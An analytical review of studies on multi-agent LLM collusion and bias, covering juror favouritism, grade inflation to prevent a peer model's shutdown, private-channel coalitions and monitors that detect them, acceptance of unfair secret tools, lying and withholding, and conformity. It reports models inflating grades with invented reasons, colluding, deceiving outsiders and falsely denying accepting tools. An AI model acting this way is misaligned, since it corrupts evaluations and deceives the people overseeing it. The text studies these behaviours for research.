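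A group can also remove an innocent player without a voting bloc. AI Digest's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game with hidden saboteurs in which DeepSeek accused GPT-5, which was not a saboteur, and every other agent voted against GPT-5 too. The weaker models also made mistakes that looked like sabotage to the stronger ones. Someone who saw only the unanimous vote might suspect a conspiracy, but the other agents may have just trusted a bad argument.

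### Jurors and finalists from the same company

Favouritism is easier to detect in Agent Island's final vote than in its elimination votes. Jurors choose between two finalists and have nothing left to win, so they have no reason to vote strategically. In an elimination vote, a player may remove a strong rival that it would otherwise favour.

Murphy looked at games whose finalists came from different companies. For each of 3,601 pairs of a juror and a finalist, the data record whether the juror voted for the finalist and whether the same company made both.

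Some companies' finalists were popular with jurors in general, so a simple count of votes for finalists from the juror's own company would be misleading. Murphy's regression therefore gives each company's finalists their own baseline, the chance that a juror from another company votes for them. The baselines ranged from about 41% for Google and xAI to 61% for OpenAI. The regression estimates that a juror from the finalist's own company is 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for it than a juror from another company. The 95% interval, which allows for votes in the same game being related, is 4.7 to 11.8 points.

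Murphy also estimated the effect separately for each company.

| Finalist's company | Extra support from its own company's jurors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +15.7 points | 10.2 to 21.3 |
| Google | +10.4 points | −3.0 to 23.7 |
| xAI | +7.5 points | −2.1 to 17.1 |
| All other companies together | +3.8 points | −6.7 to 14.3 |
| Anthropic | +3.7 points | −1.7 to 9.1 |

Only the OpenAI estimate is clearly above zero. The Google and xAI data are compatible with no effect, although Murphy describes the effect as concentrated among Google, OpenAI and xAI finalists. The Anthropic interval includes both zero and the overall average of 8.3, so the data don't rule out favouritism among Anthropic's models. There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's effect is larger than Anthropic's, since the gap is 12 points, or about three standard errors if the two estimates are treated as independent.

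The 8.3-point difference probably overstates how much related jurors differ from neutral ones, because the comparison group includes jurors related to the other finalist, who presumably favour that finalist.

A lean of this size can matter in a close vote. If each of the five jurors votes independently and has a 58.3% chance of choosing a particular finalist, that finalist wins about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if no juror leans either way. The effect is usually smaller, because only some of the jurors will be related to a finalist. If one juror has this lean and the others have none, the finalist wins 53% of the time, and if two have it, 56%.

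This favouritism also complicates the skill ratings. Murphy's scoring model assumes that a player's skill doesn't depend on who else is in the game, but a finalist with related models on the jury has an advantage that wouldn't show up in a rating based on other games.

### Why a juror might back a relative

Some of the effect might come from better judgement rather than favouritism. OpenAI's best models were the strongest players, and strong players may be better at recognising strong play. OpenAI jurors would then vote for OpenAI finalists more often than weaker jurors do. Murphy's baselines don't rule this out, since each one averages over all jurors from other companies, strong and weak. They also treat GPT-5.5 and much weaker OpenAI models as equally popular. To test this explanation, one could check whether OpenAI jurors also give extra support to the strongest finalists from other companies.

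A juror's vote may also depend on what happened earlier in the game. If related models ally more often, a juror may favour a related finalist because the two were partners or because the finalist never voted against it. The logs record who talked to whom and who voted for whom, so a researcher could compare the votes of related and unrelated jurors that had the same dealings with the finalist.

If jurors still favour finalists from their own company after those checks, they may be responding to a familiar style. Models from one company often structure and phrase their answers alike, so a juror could find such a pitch clearer without recognising that the finalist came from the same company. The juror may also share the finalist's taste in arguments. A model trained to value explicit rules and consistency will like a finalist that says it followed an explicit rule consistently. To favour its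 own kind deliberately, a juror would also have to guess from the pitch which company made the finalist, and care about the answer.

An experiment could separate these explanations by having another model rewrite every final pitch in the same style. If the lean disappeared, style was probably responsible; otherwise, the arguments themselves would be a more likely cause. The experimenter could then label the finalists with company names, some of them false. A juror voting to help its own company should favour finalists labelled with that company's name, even when the label is false.

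Models that grade answers provide a little evidence of this kind. *UDA* (2025), a paper on correcting biased model judges, cites a finding that large models favour their own answers when the answers are anonymous, but less so when they see the models' real names, while smaller models do the reverse. For large models at least, this fits an unconscious preference for familiar text better than deliberate self-favouritism, although a model that sees its own name may also be trying to look fair.

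The jurors' written reasons are weaker evidence. A juror that never mentions a finalist's company may still have responded to the finalist's style. Zhu and colleagues found that models often acted on advice that they left out of their stated plans. Jurors may also behave differently because they know they are in a game. Murphy notes that nothing real is at stake and that models may notice they are being tested. Because the game permits manipulation, its results are better evidence of what models can do than of what they would choose to do elsewhere.

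### Models that judge their relatives' answers

Grading experiments avoid some of these problems, because every judge sees the same answers and has no history with the models that wrote them. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers to 194 prompts. Each judge compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers.

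One way to measure a judge's favouritism is to compare its support for its own family's answers with other judges' support for the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the available support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%, so its bias is 7.6 points. Comparing the 62.0% with the Qwen judge's average of 46.0% for other families' answers would suggest a bias of 16 points, but part of that gap exists because the other judges also liked Qwen's answers. The Yi judge has the same bias of 7.6 points, even though it gave Yi's answers slightly less support than it gave the others, because the other judges rated Yi's answers much lower still. Murphy's baseline for each company serves the same purpose as this comparison.

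By this measure, all four judges favoured their own family, by margins ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. The average was 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). This is close to the Agent Island figure, though choosing between two written answers differs from voting for a finalist.

Awuni and colleagues also measured how predictable each judge found the text. On average, a judge gave each token (a word or part of a word) a probability of about 50% in its own family's answers and 25% in other answers. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated favouritism by 61%. This doesn't prove that judges prefer text because it is predictable, since something else, such as similar training, could make a judge find an answer both more predictable and better.

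Favouritism did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for which answer two human readers preferred, so differences in quality are a less likely explanation. However, the readers agreed on only about two-thirds of the answers. A general measure of similarity in style and content didn't predict the judges' choices, but it wasn't designed to detect surface habits such as bulleted lists, so a more specific kind of stylistic familiarity could still play a part.

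The order of the answers also had a large effect. In 55% of comparisons, a judge picked a different winner when the order was reversed, and for Gemma the figure was 79%. Indecision alone can't explain a rate above 50%, because a judge that independently picks a given answer with probability p each time contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. In Agent Island, the finalists pitch in random order, so a similar order bias among jurors would make the result noisier but shouldn't favour relatives.

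Other studies find that family favouritism is common but not universal. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge scored its own family 2.8 points lower than other judges did. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that can judge images as well as text, and found a positive bias in nine of twelve pairings of a Qwen-based judge with another Qwen-based model.

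The same model family can look biased in one study and neutral in another. Claude judges favoured models from their own family in *Play Favorites*, while Anthropic's jurors showed no clear preference for theirs in Agent Island. It is therefore better to measure a panel's bias on the task at hand than to rely on a published figure for the model.

A judge that prefers familiar text and votes for it is voting sincerely, so this kind of favouritism is neither manipulation nor collusion, and a strategy-proof rule wouldn't remove it. Awuni and colleagues recommend that no model family with a candidate in the contest dominate the panel of judges.

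### Raising a grade to prevent a shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* provides stronger evidence of insincere grading. In some of its scenarios, a model graded another model's poor work and could learn from the task materials that a low grade would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody told the graders to prevent the shutdown, but they sometimes raised a failing grade.

The graders' written reasoning suggests that some of these grades were deliberate. According to Fortune, Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scores against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons to count wrong answers as right, and noted that this would lift the other model above the threshold. If the reasoning reflects what the models were doing, this is manipulation. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused some tasks and called the shutdown unethical. A refusal can also obstruct an evaluation,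 but it doesn't produce a false grade.

It is hard to say how common inflated grades were. The paper's abstract gives rates of up to 99%, but this is the maximum across all the behaviours the researchers tested, and the highest rates Fortune quotes are not for grading. The researchers also measured inflation as a difference from a baseline, so their grading figures are not the share of runs with a dishonest grade.

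*Peer preservation in LLMs*, the replication mentioned earlier, mostly found the same pattern across five models, with more protection for peers that had a better record of cooperation. It could not confirm the size of the effect. Its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points, and the original researchers also got different results when they reran that model. Since the graders protected human employees about as much as AI agents, the study offers little evidence that jurors in Agent Island vote to help their own kind. The effect of past cooperation is more consistent with jurors rewarding former allies.

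The main objection is that the scenarios were staged. The company was fictional, the researchers designed the work to fail, and a company file or similar record gave the grader a trust score for its colleague. A model could easily treat this as a story about loyalty and act out a role in it, or detect that it was being tested. Fortune reports that the researchers themselves list role-playing and imitation of patterns in the training data among the possible explanations.

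Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing the assigned goal. This matters because Google DeepMind had found that models in earlier shutdown experiments rarely schemed to protect themselves once such language was removed. Song's point doesn't fully answer the objection that the models were playing a role, since the trust scores and the threatened shutdown could suggest a plot without any such instruction. But a grade inflated as part of a role is still wrong, and it causes the same problem for a company that relies on it.

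One precaution is to not tell the grader what the consequences of a grade are, so that it has no reason to change the grade to prevent a shutdown. This is easier in a single evaluation than in a permanent committee, where agents may learn from experience what happens to colleagues who get low grades.

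## Private channels between cooperating agents: the COLOSSEUM audits

Each agent in this section chooses its own part of a joint plan, such as which software ticket to work on or which hour to keep free for a meeting, and the group's decision is the combination of these choices rather than the result of a vote. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether two members of such a team would favour themselves at the others' expense if they could talk in private.

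A coalition can steer a joint plan or a vote in two ways. It can use the choices it controls, as agents 3 and 4 did when they both ranked A last. It can also tell the other agents things that change their choices, which the examples with fixed rankings left out. A committee that discusses a question before voting is vulnerable to both.

### From a joint objective to coalition advantage

The method starts with a joint objective, which scores every possible combination of the agents' choices by adding up the individual agents' rewards. Every agent is prompted to maximize this total. The agents exchange messages on shared boards, then each commits to a choice. The software comes from an earlier testbed that Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Terrarium*.

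Suppose four agents each choose one of five tickets, with the rewards below. Agents that choose the same ticket each lose 10 points.

| Agent | Build | Test | Review | Docs | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| R | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| S | 1 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

The best plan gives Build to R, Test to P, Review to Q and Docs to S, for a total of 29. Now suppose P and Q have a private channel. They agree that P will take Build and Q will take Review, and they tell R that someone has already taken Test. R believes them and settles for Triage, while S takes Docs. The total is 8 + 6 + 1 + 6 = 21. The *overall regret* is the shortfall from the best plan, 29 − 21 = 8.

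An agent's own regret is the amount it could have gained by changing only its own choice. R could have had 5 points from Test instead of 1 from Triage, so its regret is 4. None of the others could have done better by switching alone, so their regret is 0. *Coalition advantage* is the outsiders' average regret minus the coalition's average regret:

(4 + 0)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 2

If R had ignored the lie and taken Test, the total would have been 25, still 4 points short of the best plan. But no agent could then have gained by switching alone, so the coalition advantage would be 0. By this definition, coalition advantage reflects the lie to R but not P's decision to take a ticket that was worth more to R. Overall regret reflects both, but doesn't show who benefited.

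Coalition advantage can also be positive when nobody has colluded, because outsiders make mistakes of their own. Nakamura and colleagues therefore run the same tasks without a private channel and report the difference.

The COLOSSEUM audits also use GPT-5.4, a language model, to judge the agents' messages. It gives a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5, averaged over three versions of the question. One version is about whether collusion occurred, and the other two are about attempts to influence or deceive agents on other boards.

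### The three tasks

In the software task, each agent represents an engineer with particular skills and limited hours, and claims at most one ticket. The joint score rises with the number and priority of tickets claimed. It falls with every duplicate claim and with the cost of the work, which is higher for an engineer who has the wrong skills or too little time. Each agent knows only its own costs, so the team depends on what its members report.

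In the hospital task, most agents represent departments, such as radiology or surgery, and schedule patients who need several treatments in a set order. Another agent, the provisioner, moves supplies such as anaesthetics between hospitals. Each patient who completes every step adds 1,000 points to the score, minus one for each hour from arrival to the end of treatment. Each step the agents fail to schedule subtracts 500 points, and each supply shortage subtracts 300.

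The meeting task comes from Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein's *CoLLAB*, a set of benchmarks for cooperating agents. The agents assign meetings to time slots so that as many people as possible can attend, and some agents have constraints that the others can't see.

### Nineteen models with a private channel

For the main test, the researchers chose two agents at random and gave them a private channel. The prompt presented this channel exactly like the public one and did not hint at collusion. Each of 19 models played ten random versions of the task with the private channel and the same ten without it. In a second condition, the prompt also told the pair that they belonged to a secret coalition and must maximise its joint reward.

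| Change from the version without a private channel | Channel only | Channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Judge's score rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

According to the paper's abstract, most models showed a propensity to collude when they had a secret channel. The rise in 11 of 19 models without the instruction only weakly supports this. If the channel had no effect, each model would be about as likely to show a rise as a fall, and 11 or more would show a rise about 32% of the time. The 15 rises with the instruction are stronger evidence, since 15 or more would occur only about 1% of the time, so the instruction probably changed what the agents chose.

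The paper's significance tests show the same pattern for the uninstructed agents. With a private channel, coalition advantage, which reflects what the agents did, rose by an average of 0.31. The 95% interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so this is not a reliable change, and the channel may have had no effect or even hurt the pair. The judge's score, which reflects what the agents wrote, rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71, which is very unlikely to be chance.

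Half a point on the judge's scale is not much. In the simplest version of the question, a score of 1 means very weak hints of collusion, and 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. The judge may also give a higher score just because two agents plan privately, even if their plans are harmless.

Nakamura and colleagues compared the judge's ratings of 36 transcripts with those of three people. On two versions of the question, the judge agreed with any two raters about as well as the third rater did. On the other version, the judge's rank correlation with two raters was 0.42, compared with 0.66 for the third rater, though 36 transcripts are too few to be sure of the difference.

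GPT-4.1 mini showed a large rise in coalition advantage, so the researchers extended its test to 50 versions of the task. The average rise was 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They call this exploratory because they picked the model for its high result. The 50 versions also seem to include the ten that made it stand out, which would inflate the estimate. Larger models tended to show a smaller effect, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a low coalition advantage on all three tasks, even with the instruction. Only six models ran on all three tasks.

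Even a clear rise in coalition advantage would not prove that secrecy caused it. The channel also lets the pair exchange more messages than the others, and two agents that talk more may plan better. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these effects. Another control group, in which the pair gets an extra channel that everyone can read, could help.

### Collusion on paper, and results without a visible plan

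Agents sometimes planned to collude and then didn't, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". They found it often in Kimi K2 models, which privately discussed favouring the coalition but then made choices that did little for it. To check whether other agents had taken the best tickets first, the researchers let the colluding pair choose before everyone else. The pair still failed to take the better tickets available and gained no significant advantage.

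Kimi K2 agents told only to maximise the coalition's reward gained more than agents whose prompts encouraged deception and manipulation. This may be because a coalition that focuses on misleading others neglects its own choices.

Conversely, two GPT-4.1 mini agents increased their coalition advantage by 18.5% even though the judge found little wrong with their messages. The paper calls this hidden collusion, but the evidence doesn't establish that, since the agents could have gained through luck or ordinary planning.

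Across the 19 models, changes in the judge's score were only weakly correlated with changes in coalition advantage (−0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it), and neither correlation differs significantly from zero. With so few models, a weak positive correlation is still possible, but a strong one is unlikely. Choosing the model with the cleanest messages would therefore give a company little assurance about what its agents do.

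The sample logs show how style can affect the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, whose score did not change, named the ticket they wanted and the reason in one sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, whose score rose, wrote long messages listing skills and costs. In one of these, an agent suggested that a colleague take a review ticket because the colleague could do it at lower cost, which is the kind of coordination the joint objective rewards.

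### Role, persuasion and the network

In the hospital task, it mattered a great deal who was in the coalition. The researchers gave coalitions three aims: to gain reward quietly while keeping the overall result normal, to gain reward regardless of the harm to others, and to damage the overall result even if doing so hurt the coalition itself.

Coalitions that included the provisioner usually succeeded. When they pursued their own reward, overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, no worse than with honest agents, yet the coalition usually did better than the other agents. Someone who monitored only the hospital's total performance would not have noticed the collusion. When these coalitions tried to do damage, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30.

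Coalitions of departments had less success, because a department controls little beyond its own schedule. Coalitions that tried to gain quietly had regret of 0.20 to 0.32 themselves. In a voting committee, the agent that sets the agenda or draws up the shortlist has a position like the provisioner's and deserves closer monitoring than an agent with a single vote.

Persuasion gave less consistent results. In the software task, colluding agents tried presenting a bad ticket as good for the other agent (which Nakamura and colleagues call helpful misdirection), claiming an organiser's authority, or offering a favour and asking for something in return. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that persuasion generally reduced the coalition's regret and that helpful misdirection was the most consistent tactic.

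The averages in the paper's appendix only partly support this. They cover three models, three tactics and three networks, and the coalition's regret fell in 13 of the 27 combinations and rose in 14. Helpful misdirection reduced regret in five of nine cases, the same number as claims of authority, but it never increased regret by more than about 40%, while the other two tactics sometimes nearly tripled it. Judging from the logs, the reason may be that the colluders steered everyone away from the best ticket and then both claimed it.

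Persuasion reduced the coalition's regret in seven of nine cases in a star network, where all messages pass through one central agent. It did so in three of nine cases when every agent could write to every other, and in three of nine in a random network. But each average comes from only five runs, and runs with the same settings often ranged from 0 to 10 or more, so these differences could easily be noise.

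In the meeting task, several GPT-4.1 mini agents repeated the same false claim, for example that a colleague was away all week. On most networks, the other agents' belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it. This resembles adding copies of a voter, because the listeners treated the agents as separate witnesses even though five agents repeating one agreed story give no more evidence than one.

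The liars affected the final schedule less than they affected beliefs. When each liar targeted a different colleague, they damaged the schedule more, but fewer agents believed any one claim. Belief stayed particularly low in networks where agents were at most two steps apart, because an honest agent could check the claim with a neighbour.

### Auditing messages and checking claims

Nakamura and colleagues tested two countermeasures. In the first, a monitor read the private channel and reported any coalition to the whole team on the public board. They made 40 paired runs of the software task, using GPT-5.4 mini for both the agents and the monitor, with a prompt that told two agents to collude. The monitor cut coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The 95% interval for the reduction is 0.71 to 6.06, so the monitor clearly helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

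The monitor must flag any private agreement between two agents about which tickets to take or leave, even if the agreement affects no one else, so it would also report two honest engineers who agree not to duplicate each other's work. That may be acceptable if the report only makes their plan public, but a system that punished every flagged agent would discourage useful coordination. The method also requires access to the private channel, which an operator may have inside its own system but not when the agents belong to different companies.

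The second countermeasure let every agent in the meeting task see an unchangeable record of the targeted colleague's real availability. Agents accepted the false claim in 8 of 40 cases without the record and in none of 40 with it, although the liars sent about as many messages either way. This works well for claims that a record can settle, but it would do less against a colluder that calls a ticket a good fit for someone's skills. In the paper, successful persuasion relied on claims that were hard to verify.

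Detection is also easier in these experiments because the researchers know which agents belong to the coalition, while an investigator would first have to find them. Six agents form 15 possible pairs, and the pair with the highest advantage may look suspicious even if every agent is honest. Each task ends after one set of choices, so agents can't build trust, return favours or punish a partner that breaks a deal. Most teams consisted of copies of a single model, so it is unclear how mixed teams would behave.

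### Accepting a tool that the offer calls unfair

In the COLOSSEUM tests, the researchers created the private channel, but agents can also set one up themselves. OpenAI agents did this during a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) studied a case in between, where someone offers an agent a secret advantage that it can refuse.

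They used two four-player games. In *Liar's Bar*, players put cards face down and claim that they match a target card, and the next player may challenge the claim. The loser of a challenge risks elimination. In *Cleanup*, players collect apples that grow only if someone keeps a river clean, and they can briefly freeze one another.

Agents were offered a tool, either a private channel or secret strategic hints, and were told explicitly that it was unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98% of the time.

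Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused the offer. Zeng and Rudzicz then reworded it so that it still described private, exclusive access but no longer mentioned unfairness or fighting other players. They later tested four newer models. The table shows how often each model accepted.

| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, called unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
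|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Adding an ethical warning cut acceptance to between 0% and 16% among the larger models in the original group, but some of the small ones still accepted most offers. Anyone who wanted agents to collude would leave the warning out, so a model's refusal of the openly unfair offer is a poor guide to what it will do in practice.

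Accepting a tool inside a game may not be misconduct. The original offer said it came from the game's designer, so a player might reasonably treat it as part of the rules, as private deals were in Agent Island. When the researchers removed the designer from the offer, most models still accepted almost every time, though GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell to 52%. Removing the instruction to win also affected some models. Without it, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time instead of 100%, while the eight models with downloadable weights didn't change. The neutral offer is harder to interpret because it gives the agent less reason to think anyone would object.

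The tools affected play, at least among the four small models tested in full games. In *Liar's Bar*, pairs with a private channel went from challenging 98% of the time to 31%, and 74% of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. Their average score tripled. In *Cleanup*, the pair gained little, but the other players' scores fell almost to zero.

Because both partners had to agree, one model could stop a coalition from forming by refusing. GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for 97% of the hints it accepted, and Claude always refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to a working alliance. A committee of different models may get some protection this way until the willing agents learn which others will agree.

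Zeng and Rudzicz also asked the newer models whether they had accepted the tool. If the prompt said the observer could check the record, they nearly always told the truth. If the observer would see only their answer, Claude Sonnet 5 denied accepting the tool every time, the two OpenAI models denied it in up to 47% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 never denied it. Claude Sonnet 5 usually denied accepting fair tools as well, so its denials weren't specific to collusion. Still, an operator who wants to know whether agents share a private channel should look at the system's logs instead of asking the agents.

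### Deception without strategic prompts

A prompt that mentions coalitions, unfair advantages or winning may suggest the behaviour researchers want to study. Agents also mislead each other without such prompts. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a game about shared resources declared their next move. Their declarations were false 44% of the time when the rules didn't permit lying, and 65% when they did.

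An agent whose declaration turns out to be false may have changed its mind, though, rather than lied. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues recorded each agent's private plan before its public announcement to see whether it already intended to break its word. But their agents had to announce something, so they couldn't choose to stay silent.

*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, describes a later experiment in which agents could stay silent. GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources for a settlement and talked freely. Their goals were written as a story that didn't mention deception or strategy. When all the agents had compatible goals, 29% of their messages were deceptive, compared with 22% among agents with competing goals. The competing agents also talked less and hoarded resources, so the gap was even wider when measured per opportunity to deceive. Outright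 fabrication became two to seven times more common as the settlement's resources ran down.

Agents with compatible goals deceived on impulse in about four rounds for every one in which they had planned to deceive. Competing agents usually planned their deception. In 61% to 93% of the rounds where an agent had planned to deceive, it sent no deceptive message and instead withheld information, so a judge that looked for lies in the messages would have missed the deception.

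The rates in these studies can't be compared directly because Zeng and Rudzicz count accepted offers, Shi and colleagues count messages and rounds, and COLOSSEUM's main result counts models whose agents did better than in a control run. A model could also do badly on one test and well on another. It might accept every private channel and use it for nothing, as the Kimi K2 agents nearly did, or refuse every channel but keep useful facts to itself.

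When agents vote on a factual question, withholding information can be as effective as lying. A validator that has found a bug can stay silent during the discussion, let the others approve the code, and even vote against it to keep its own voting record accurate. To test for this, a researcher could give one agent a fact that should change the group's decision, vary what the agent stands to gain from the result, and see whether it shares the fact before the vote.

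## Large groups of models that agree without a plan

The coalitions described so far relied on some means of coordination, such as a private channel, a promise or an instruction. Agents can also vote as a bloc without any of these. They may join the majority when they see one another's votes, and they may make the same mistakes even when they don't. Neither behavior is collusion, because no agent is pursuing a hidden aim, but either can affect the result just as much.

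### Following the majority

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave groups of identical agents a choice between two meaningless options, "k" and "z". Half the agents started with each option. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw every other agent's current choice, listed under random names, and had to say which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and the prompt included no instruction to agree and no reward for agreeing.

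In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo all settled on the same option in each of 20 runs. Agents running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

Nearly all the models followed one formula. Let m be the first option's lead as a share of the group, from −1 to 1. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is

½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

where β, the *majority force*, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. In a group split 60 to 40, m is 0.2. An agent with β = 0 ignores the others and joins the larger side half the time. With β = 1 it does so 60% of the time, which only reproduces the split. With β = 3.5 it does so 80% of the time, so the majority grows quickly.

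A larger group needs a stronger majority force (β) to agree completely, because it has more agents that may dissent by chance. When everyone else agrees, an agent dissents with a probability of roughly e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore averages less than one dissenter per round only if β is above ½ ln N, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

Most models' majority force also weakened as the group grew. It fell to the threshold at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Beyond that size, the time to reach consensus grows exponentially. GPT-4 Turbo reached consensus in a group of 1,000, but the researchers ran that test only once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest group they tested, so its limit is unknown.

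ScienceAlert points out that the choice had no correct answer and no consequences, so the agents had no reason to resist the majority. When the options were labeled "yes" and "no", models strongly preferred "yes".

A later study, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used 100 pairs of opinions on which models often do lean one way. The formula needs one more number, h, for the strength of that leaning:

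½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

If h is small compared with the majority force, a group can get stuck on the option its members would otherwise reject. Fifty Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" settled on the first. When 45 of the 50 started with the second, nearly every run ended there. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the agents chose renewable energy whatever the starting split. The researchers estimate that Gemma groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, and ChatGPT groups on about 30%. They call this misalignment, by which they mean a conflict with the group's own leaning, not with human values.

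Temporary pressure can have the same effect. The researchers took a group of 50 agents and added 35 that never changed their opinion. They removed the 35 once the group had switched, and the group did not switch back. According to the paper's abstract, small numbers of adversarial agents can do this, but these 35 made up 41% of the enlarged group. On the energy question, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

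A committee of agents that votes openly and in turn can end up agreeing without a plan, because a few early votes can sway all the later ones. Having every agent cast a first ballot before seeing any other votes would preserve their separate opinions.

### Conventions that no agent chose

Agents can reach a common choice even if none of them sees the whole group. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports an experiment with populations of 24 agents. Two agents at a time, drawn at random, each named a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if not. Each agent remembered its last five meetings, but the prompt didn't mention that it belonged to a population. With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using the same letter within about 15 rounds.

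Populations settled on some letters more often than others, even when single agents had no preference between them. With only Q and M to choose from, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memories picked each about half the time, yet populations usually settled on M. The bias appeared in how agents responded to past rounds. An agent that had tried M, then Q, and failed to match both times went back to M 85% of the time. An agent that had tried Q, then M, and failed both times went back to Q only 45% of the time. Tests of a single agent with an empty memory would not detect this bias.

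In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured how the effect changes with group size. They used the same game with four models and eleven pairs of socially loaded words, and found three patterns.

- *Interaction strengthened a bias.* Agents that slightly preferred one word settled on it far more often than that preference would suggest.
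- *Interaction created a bias.* GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three chose "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of 100 98%, and groups of 1,000 every time.
- *Interaction reversed a bias.* A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

In a small group, a few lucky early matches can decide the outcome. In a large group, luck averages out, and the outcome depends on a slight tendency in how agents respond to their history. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. When the words were "her" and "his", groups of agents from two of the models settled on "her" and groups from the other two settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences.

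Larger groups found it harder to agree in De Marzo's experiments, but in Flint and colleagues' simulations they almost always agreed, and their choice became more predictable. An agent in the naming game responds only to its recent partners, so the list it has to consider doesn't grow with the group. To reach these sizes, Flint and colleagues recorded each model's probability of choosing each word after every possible history and simulated the agents from those records. The simulations closely matched direct runs of the models. Every group consisted of copies of a single model, so it isn't clear what a mixed group would do.

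A *committed minority* of agents that always use the alternative can also overturn a convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that the share needed ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B, or about one agent in 48, to a majority of 67% with Llama 2 70B. It also depended on the convention, since populations gave up the less favoured letter more easily. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned it with no committed agents. An earlier experiment with people supports a threshold of about 25%, but for AI agents there seems to be no single figure designers can rely on.

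### The same wrong answer

Agents that never communicate can still vote as a bloc if they make the same mistakes. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times, which amounts to a vote among 50 copies that cannot see each other's answers. On difficult science questions, at least 40 of GPT-4.1's 50 answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

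Different models share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

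The comparison with random picking somewhat exaggerates the problem. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people answering independently would probably also agree more often than chance. But shared errors harm a committee's vote whether they come from a flaw its members have in common or from a tempting wrong answer.

Better models do not solve this. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after controlling for the company that made them and other shared features. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a measure that adjusts for accuracy and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

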